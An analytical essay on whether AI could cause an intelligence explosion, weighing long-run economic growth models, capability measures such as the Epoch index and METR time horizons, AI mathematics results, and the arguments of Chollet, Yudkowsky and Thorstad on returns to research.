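The full model in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for the explosion, with a median of 2047. Roodman called this implausible and took it as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a forecast of infinite output. If the economy in the model can also use up natural resources, an explosion can turn into a collapse.

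Roodman (2026) has the same median date. He reports that most past observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model would have predicted. If the model's uncertainty were well judged, only about a fifth of the observations would fall in that range, so the model may allow for more randomness than the record contains.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* describes how the economist Robin Hanson looked for sudden jumps in the growth rate of the world economy. By his estimates, output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 1,000 years after they began farming, and about every 15 years since the Second World War. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. According to Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?*, Hanson's figures rest on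 "educated guesses by various economic historians".

| | Shape of past growth | What it implies for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, world output | One curve, faster than exponential | An explosion, with a median date of 2047 |
| Hanson, world output | Exponential periods with jumps between them | Possibly another jump, after which output doubles within weeks or months |
| Philippon, TFP in the leading economy | Straight lines with breaks between them | The same gain each year until the next major technology |

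All three describe an acceleration over the whole record. They disagree about what happens between the accelerations, and that is what determines the forecast.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates of population and output before modern times are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration, and that the record might just as well contain one or two separate jumps. He also rejected the hypothesis that B equals 1, meaning that the growth rate rises in direct proportion to the size of the economy.

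Roodman replied in the comments that B doesn't need to be 1, because extrapolating the curve leads to a singularity for any value above 0. He is right about the mathematics, but this doesn't make the early figures more reliable. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so economists can estimate early output largely from population, which is itself uncertain. The series therefore mostly tracks population at first and depends much more on incomes later. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, by a writer who relies on the accelerating pattern elsewhere, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with that pattern.

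### The break around 1960

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. World population, now a little over 8 billion, has not followed that curve. Its growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

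World output departed from its earlier trend at about the same time. *1960 The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* graphs how long the world economy took to double at different dates. For most of history, the doubling time falls along a nearly straight line that points to the early twenty-first century. After about 1960, it stops falling. The time axis is logarithmic and counts back from 2020, much like the one on Kurzweil's chart. However, the graph plots estimates of output, so listing more recent events could not by itself create the pattern.

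The next table compares the 1960s with the 2010s in round figures.

| | 1960s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| World output (1960s = 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Growth in output | 5% a year | 3% a year |
| Output added each year | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Output per person (1960s = 1) | 1 | 2.3 |
| Growth in output per person | 3% a year | 1.8% a year |
| Output per person added each year | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The economy's percentage growth rate fell, but the amount of output it added each year tripled, so growth was much faster than linear. Growth in output per person was closer to linear, because the annual gain rose by only about a third.

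Jones's formula can explain the break with the same degree of diminishing returns throughout, so the break doesn't mean that discoveries suddenly became harder around 1960. Suppose λ is 1 and researchers are a fixed share of the population.

| Population | Growth of technology |
|---|---|
| Rises fast enough as technology improves | Growth rate rises, as on a hyperbola |
| Grows by a fixed n% a year | Growth rate settles at n/β per cent a year |
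| Stays constant | Growth rate falls towards zero |

For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Growth accelerated only when population rose quickly enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses this kind of model to explain why growth sped up over the long run but not since 1880. That date fits the richest economies better than the world as a whole.

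The feedback weakened when richer people began to have fewer children. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that the economist Michael Kremer's model, in which larger populations grow faster, fits the data until perhaps two centuries ago and then fails for this reason. World population growth continued to rise until the 1960s because people in many poorer countries had not yet begun to have fewer children. Poorer countries were also adopting existing technology, so world output could accelerate after growth in the leading economies had levelled off.

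Roodman's model has only one variable, world output, so it can't represent a change in how many children people have. He acknowledged in his 2020 paper that a model with more variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades. His median date of 2047 assumes that a larger economy still leads to faster growth, which has not happened for about 60 years. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way for that pattern to resume.

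### Two claims about self-improving systems

These data can be used to test two sweeping claims from 2017. Chollet claimed that self-improving systems never grow exponentially, and Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world output on almost any timescale refutes this.

The world economy is a fair test of Chollet's claim, because people use its output to build the tools, schools and laboratories that help them produce more. If the economy had grown linearly since the 1960s, its growth rate would have fallen from 5% to 1% by the time it was five times as large, but the rate in the 2010s was still about 3%. Linear growth fits the record even less well over several centuries. Additional people and machines are part of the system that is supposed to be improving itself, because the economy supports the people and makes the machines. This answers an objection Chollet could make, that much of the growth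 came from them.

His argument would be stronger if it used output per person since the 1960s or US TFP since the 1930s, both of which have been fairly close to linear. But neither shows that self-improving systems must grow linearly, since TFP accelerated at least three times in the centuries before that.

Yudkowsky's claim is also too strong, because linear and exponential growth look nearly the same over short periods. If an economy grows by exactly 3% a year for ten years, the best-fitting straight line stays within about 0.6% of its actual output. Over 20 years the gap reaches only about 2%, which an ordinary recession could hide. For most of the farming era, growth was so slow and the estimates are so poor that a graph covering a few centuries couldn't rule out linear growth either.

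Over longer modern periods, the graph rules out linear growth in total output, but that doesn't mean growth was exponential. Output grew faster than exponentially for centuries before 1960, as the growth rate rose, and more slowly since then, as the rate has fallen. An exponential curve may still fit the whole period from 1900 to 2020 quite well, because the rise and the fall partly cancel out.

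## Measured trends in artificial intelligence

In his 2012 essay, Chollet also wrote that AI, his own field, had followed "slow, noticeably linear growth since the 50s", and that computers had become a million times faster since 1960 while algorithm libraries had become only a few times better. He did not measure progress in AI or physics, and measuring it in AI would have been difficult in 2012. Researchers compared AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score, but a chess program and a speech recogniser had no benchmark in common. Today's language models can attempt most kinds of task, so researchers can put them on a single scale.

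### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can show a long trend, because models eventually get nearly everything right and the score stops rising. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare pupils who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

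score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its value on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, a computer can estimate which benchmarks are harder and then place every model on the same scale.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index's unit is a convention. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models' scores. The zero is also arbitrary. Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results and refits the index.

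Suppose a benchmark has an α of 0.1, and a model scores 50% on it. A model 14 points higher on the index should score about 80%, one 28 points higher 94%, and one 42 points higher 98.5%. Each 14-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about four. A straight line on the index therefore means that the odds rise exponentially, just as a straight line in chess Elo is exponential on Felten's ExpElo scale. The shape of this graph therefore can't show whether AI progress is linear or exponential.

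In *General capability*, the essay that used temperature to explain scales, Lewis (2026) goes further and argues that AI capability has no interval scale at all, because every benchmark measures something related to capability but not identical to it. A small rise in a score could be a large advance in what a model can do, or the reverse. If he is right, the index can rank models but can't show whether they are improving faster. His objection is strongest for comparisons between distant parts of the scale, and weaker when several measures with different units change pace at about the same time.

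### A steeper slope since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has since risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI found an acceleration when it extended the data back to December 2021. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though Epoch AI says scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The acceleration began five months before the first public reasoning models were released, so either the date is imprecise or reasoning models don't fully explain the acceleration.

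The next table applies those two rates, 8 and 15 points a year, to different windows.

| Periods compared | Earlier gain | Later gain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years on each side of April 2024 | 16 | 30 | 88% more |
| 18 months on each side of April 2025 | 19 | 22.5 | 18% more |
| One year on each side of April 2025 | 15 | 15 | None |

Data starting in 2022 show the pace of progress nearly doubling, while data starting in 2024 show a steady pace. The data fit a single increase in the pace of progress, which is different from a pace that keeps increasing.

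The measured trend also depends on the end date. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, so scores rose by 17 points a year between the two models. The rate is 16.5 if the period starts with o1 in December 2024, and 18 if it starts with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. All three rates are above 14, and the record at the end affects them more than the choice of starting model does.

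A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's unreleased models as well as its public ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace.

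A third reading falls between these two. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the online forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily choose between the three readings.

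### Measuring models by the length of a task

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated it by timing people on a set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. For most of them, METR hires skilled contractors and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the horizon, the curve is

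chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time a model spends on them, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

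In January 2026 METR replaced some tasks and added others. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the horizon's doubling time on the old and new task sets. The last column is calculated from the revised figures.

| Window begins | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
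| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Later starting dates give faster growth on either set of tasks, so the horizon seems to have grown faster than exponentially. However, the first row combines new estimates with old ones for the earliest models. The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. The revision lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that for GPT-5 by 55%, and such changes together shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

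The three growth rates led to very different forecasts. On the revised tasks, the best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Extended by a year, the trend since 2019 gives 19 hours, the trend since 2023 gives 37, and the trend since 2024 gives 92. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The trend since 2023 came closest, although METR had changed the tasks again by then.

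Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This falls between January's figures for the windows starting in 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show a further acceleration. Reports sometimes mix up these windows. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, which showed about seven months.

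### Criticism of METR's tasks

Measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks that were supposed to take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect METR's time horizons more than the trend in those horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in these estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that made every horizon 2.3 times too long would not change the doubling time. The trend would be wrong only if the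 error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to better workers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each multiple. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

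This could explain some of the apparent acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so models passed through the easy range early in the periods that showed the fastest growth. But the horizon kept rising quickly after that, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days.

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's scale with data on AI use by staff at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times the length of tasks that AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times the length of those at Google. He also found that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates predicted.

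Naam's comparison is good evidence that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any week-long job. METR also warns against that interpretation, and says its task times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. The comparison is weaker evidence about acceleration, because it covers only four months and staff may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate.

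In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tries to cover more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap between kinds of work at one date, so METR would have to repeat the same tasks on later models to find out whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding.

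### The same models under different conditions

In 2019 Chollet created ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests meant to measure how well a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. People could solve all of its interactive environments, while the leading models scored under 1%.

In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, below Claude Fable 5.2's 79%, so which model appears to be ahead depends on the setup. Either Astra score is a large rise in eight months. But anyone calculating a rate of progress should use the same setup for the first and last scores, and for most purposes that should be the standard one.

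New benchmarks also tend to exaggerate acceleration. Designers want a test that current models fail, so scores start near zero and can only go up. Someone who looks only at the newest benchmark will nearly always see rapid progress, much as a reader of a milestone list will find many recent entries. The Epoch index reduces this bias by including benchmarks of different ages.

AI models can score highly on a test and still be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

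Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try and its errors are independent, it has an 86% chance of being right five times in a row and a 22% chance of being right 50 times in a row. A small improvement in a high score can therefore make a large difference on long tasks. If the score rose from 97% to 99%, the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake would rise from 22% to about 61%.

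### AI in mathematics

Benchmarks usually test models on problems with known answers, whereas Chollet was writing about discoveries. Mathematics now provides a direct measure of discovery by AI, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and can check proposed solutions.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) by the news site Retraction Watch. The model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt per problem, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes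 computer-checked mathematics.

The measured output depends on what one counts. Counting papers would overstate it, as Chollet would expect, because there were nearly two manuscripts for every problem. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, but that success rate doesn't measure speed. The 372 problems also differ in importance, so they are no easier to add up than discoveries in physics.

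On 6 October OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are extremely hard to compute. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

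The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a list the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000. Because the list is that old, it is free of recency bias, and nobody chose the problems to make AI look good or bad. Mathematicians solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, between 2000 and 2025. At that rate, the chance of another solution in any given year would be about 4%, so one more solution would be only moderate evidence of a faster pace. The evidence is much stronger when other well-known problems are solved within the same two months.

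Chollet said in 2017 that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. That is no longer true if progress is measured by famous problems solved. This measure leaves out much of what mathematicians value, including new theories and good questions. AI models solved both of these conjectures, but people had posed them.

### Forecasts and effects

Another way to judge the pace of AI progress is to compare it with earlier forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Expert forecasters with strong records and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end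 of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Cotra (2026) gives a similar example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she calculated that METR's longest-running trend pointed to a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and gave a one in five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. A horizon of one working week by November would be near the top of what she thought likely.

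These errors don't prove that progress accelerated. A steady trend will also surprise people who expect it to slow down, and forecasts for a few benchmarks over 18 months can all err in the same direction. Cotra's forecast is better evidence of acceleration, because she adjusted the existing trend upwards and the actual result still seems to have been higher than she predicted.

A model's capabilities are also different from its effects on the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones, which fits METR's results on judgment.

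Their argument matters here because the Singularity is a prediction about technological change that people can't follow, and a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of such change. A hospital that takes five years to approve a new system will take about as long even if the system becomes twice as capable in the meantime. But some work depends very little on slow institutions. OpenAI's model could prove theorems without anyone's approval, and most AI research happens inside companies that already use the latest models.

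### Chollet's claim about AI

The two main scales, METR's and Epoch's, don't cover the period from the 1950s to 2012, over which Chollet said AI advanced linearly. METR's record begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and Epoch's begins with models from late 2021. The steady rise in chess programs' Elo ratings gives some support to his description, but only for chess and only when progress is measured in Elo.

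"Slow" is clearly wrong as a description of AI since 2012. In eight months, models went from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of it. "Linear" is harder to reject, because the best score on the Epoch index rose in a straight line for about two years after September 2024. The resources behind that rise grew exponentially, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This pattern matches Chollet's 2012 model, which predicts linear gains from exponentially growing resources.

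That match depends on measuring progress in points on the index, and even then it fails over a longer period. The rate of progress nearly doubled in 2024, but under linear growth it would have stayed constant. Epoch connects the change with reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Chollet expected each new approach to have less impact than the one before, but by Epoch's figures this one sped up the whole field.

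## Whether slowing human science would rule out an intelligence explosion

Even if Chollet is right that every science has advanced at a steady or falling pace while the number of scientists soared, we couldn't infer from that alone what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Advances in physics don't directly produce more physicists, but an advance in AI software could let the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones. Chollet tried to cover this case in 2012 with two simple models, one of human scientists and one of a self-improving AI.

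### Chollet's two models

The first model simulates researchers taking turns choosing from a pool of 100 discoveries, each with impact and effort scores between 0 and 100. Each researcher has 100 points of effort to spend. The first three researchers collected 801, 310 and 246 points of impact on average, which isn't the exponential decrease that Chollet describes.

With Chollet's random values, total impact in the model instead grows roughly with the square root of total effort, because researchers start with the discoveries that offer the most impact for the least effort. Two researchers should then collect 1.41 times as many points as the first one alone (1,133), and three should collect 1.73 times as many (1,387). Chollet's averages add up to 1,111 and 1,357.

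A square root gives much milder diminishing returns than Chollet's argument requires. If researchers put in 100 times as much total effort, they achieve ten times as much, so exponentially growing effort still produces exponentially growing impact, at half the rate. This holds until they have put in about a third of the effort needed to exhaust the pool. The pool contains only about 50 careers' worth of work, and researchers who arrive after it is exhausted find nothing. With a growing workforce, the simulation therefore produces exponential growth and then a halt, with at most a short, roughly linear stretch in between.

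The halt follows from the assumption that the pool of discoveries is finite. Chollet says that the pool's size changes only the scale of the graph, but that with infinitely many discoveries "you'd have progress proportional to effort".

His explanation of linear progress also confuses two assumptions that he calls "strictly equivalent". The first is that equally important discoveries take exponentially more effort. If successive discoveries take 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of effort, a thousandfold increase in total effort produces about ten more discoveries, and progress never stops. The second is that each equal amount of effort has exponentially less impact than the last. If successive units of effort contribute 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a point, the total never reaches 2, however much effort people add. Exponentially growing effort therefore produces linear progress only under the first assumption.

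Chollet's model of a self-improving AI uses the second. Each discovery makes the AI faster at finding the next one, but its impact is only a constant fraction of the previous discovery's. The total impact of all discoveries therefore has a ceiling. As the AI approaches that ceiling, its speed levels off while the impact of each discovery keeps shrinking, so its progress falls towards zero.

There is probably a limit to what anyone can discover about intelligence, but we can't work out from Chollet's model how far away it is. He concedes that if enough big discoveries are available, "you could observe a locally exponential progress rate" at the start. That early period might extend far beyond human ability.

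### One history in two units

Chollet's idea that rising difficulty cancels out rising effort works if we use his first assumption. Let A be the amount of knowledge, S the research effort per year and k a constant that sets how quickly research gets harder:

dA/dt = S × e^(−kA)

Each unit of A multiplies the effort needed for the next one by the same factor. If S grows exponentially at rate n, A soon grows by a constant n/k per year, which is the linear progress Chollet describes.

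Now let B = e^(kA) be another measure of the same knowledge. By the chain rule,

dB/dt = k × e^(kA) × dA/dt = kS

Progress in B is proportional to effort, with no diminishing returns. The discoveries, their dates and the number of researchers are the same under both measures. Measuring knowledge by A suggests that scientific progress is linear and getting exponentially harder, while measuring it by B suggests that progress is exponential and no harder than before. How progress in computer chips looks also depends on whether we count doublings or transistors.

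The choice between A and B can't affect what a self-improving AI would do. The outcome depends on how much more research effort each advance makes available. The table is based on the assumption that AI does all the research.

| Research effort that the AI supplies | Growth in B | Growth in A |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Linear | Slower and slower |
| Proportional to B | Exponential | Linear |
| Proportional to B² | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at the same date |

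The record of human science is compatible with all three rows. S grew because governments and companies hired more scientists, so the record doesn't show how S would respond if the research itself produced the researchers.

### The returns to research

Economists usually work with a more flexible formula:

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^φ

This is Jones's formula rewritten with θ as the constant and φ equal to 1 − β, so ideas get harder to find if φ is below 1. As before, λ measures how much difference extra researchers make.

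Suppose first that people do the research and their effort grows at a steady rate n. A can grow at a constant percentage rate only if S^λ grows as fast as A^(1−φ), so its growth rate settles at

λn / (1 − φ)

If λ is 1, φ is one half and research effort grows by 2% a year, technology keeps growing by 4% a year even though research productivity falls forever.

Next, suppose that AI does the research and that S is proportional to A. This would happen if A measured the efficiency of AI software, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. The formula becomes

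dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

Ord uses this formula for linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth, so A grows hyperbolically if λ + φ is greater than 1. With the numbers above, the sum is 1.5, and each doubling of A takes 29% less time than the one before. If a fixed number of people did the same research, each doubling would take 41% longer than the one before, although ideas become harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

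The condition for an explosion is equivalent to the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), being greater than 1. The returns are the number of times technology doubles each time total past research doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an example that starts with one AI writing a paper a month. Each time the AIs have written enough papers to double their efficiency, the same hardware can run twice as many.

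| Doubling | AIs at work | Progress slows | Progress explodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers in 2 months | 2 papers in 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers in 3 months | 3 papers in 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers in 4.5 months | 4.5 papers in 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both examples. In the first, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the previous one, so the work grows faster than the workforce, and the returns are about 0.6. In the second, each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers, the returns are about 1.7, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months.

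Falling research productivity alone therefore can't rule out an intelligence explosion. Research productivity fell steeply for both computer chips and the US economy, but the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply returns of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy, if λ is 1. The returns to labour alone would be lower, because the research spending in these figures also paid for equipment.

The returns also solve part of the problem with units. In this model, a doubling of AI software means twice as much automated research from the same hardware. Physics has no such unit, because nobody can say how many extra physicists general relativity was worth. Even a perfect history of physics therefore couldn't give us the number we need for AI.

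### Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky "broadly" accepted Chollet's claim that recent science had progressed linearly. He blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", and doubted that a single unified agent would have this problem. He added that human brains don't grow to hold everything scientists have learned, and that every new person has to start from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge between brains.

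These claims are about S, the supply of researchers, and λ, how well they work together. They don't require discoveries to be easier for AI. Developers can copy a trained model as soon as they have the computers to run it, whereas a new physicist needs more than 20 years of education.

Yudkowsky argues that people don't combine their efforts well, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and chess may be unusually hard to play by committee. He doesn't offer evidence that bureaucracy caused the slowdown in science, and rising difficulty could explain it equally well. He also acknowledges that physics may be running out of discoveries. AI researchers working in large groups could also have coordination problems.

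Yudkowsky's rough guess is that progress might be 50 times faster if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but their computers didn't. If we treat this as 1,000 times as much research effort, the formula gives a λ of about 0.57. An explosion would then require φ to be above 0.43, so the guess is consistent with either outcome. But it contradicts Chollet's claim that brains have never been an important bottleneck in designing AI.

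### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI wouldn't escape diminishing returns, because running out of easy discoveries "is a feature of problems, not agents". Drug companies, for example, won approval for over 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He warns that the effect of even slightly diminishing returns would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

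I think Thorstad is right that AI would face harder and harder problems, but his warning leaves out the growth of the AI workforce, which also compounds. In Forethought's second example, the eleventh doubling requires about 58 times as many papers as the first, but by then there are 1,024 times as many AIs to write them. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns. To use them as an argument against one, he would need to show that they are steep enough to prevent it.

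His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but the last tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. That limit rises to a hundredfold if AI takes over 99% of the process, and to a thousandfold at 99.9%. A bottleneck therefore stops the acceleration only if some tasks stay hard to automate for a long time. Even a lasting tenfold speed-up would matter, because it would bring a decade of progress every year, as Ord points out.

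Thorstad also cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power has brought at most linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the prediction of oil reserves. The gains in chess and Go are linear only because the research measures them in Elo ratings. Thorstad invites believers to suggest other metrics that show exponential growth. METR's time horizon has since become an obvious candidate, although the tasks METR uses to measure it are tidier than most real work.

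Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticises the evidence for an explosion. Chalmers supports the idea that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. In effect, he has chosen a period that favours his conclusion. As Thorstad objects, the comparison rests on a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made.

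Part of the disagreement is about how to define an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he reasonably asks for very strong evidence of that. *rebooting the singularity*, which defends the hypothesis against such criticisms, requires only a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems can contribute to AI research. An explosion that hit a bottleneck after a few years could meet this definition but not Thorstad's.

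### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate the returns for software by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. Forethought collected the following figures, all but the last from Epoch AI.

| Type of software | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error from limited data | 1.6 |
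| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gave most weight to image recognition because it is the closest to today's leading AI systems. It then raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training. It later lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, which they would not have in an explosion driven by software alone. Both adjustments are judgments, and the final range runs from well below 1 to well above it.

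Newer estimates have not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. The 90% ranges for two of these areas include values below 1. If the returns stayed at these levels after AI took over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

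That timetable uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume that λ can't exceed 1. With a λ of 1 and the same returns, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

These estimates have other weaknesses. They measure research effort by the number of people who published papers in a field, which could make the returns look too high or too low. They are also based on the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the efficiency of using one. Some of the improvement attributed to researchers may also have come from faster computers, which would make the returns look too high.

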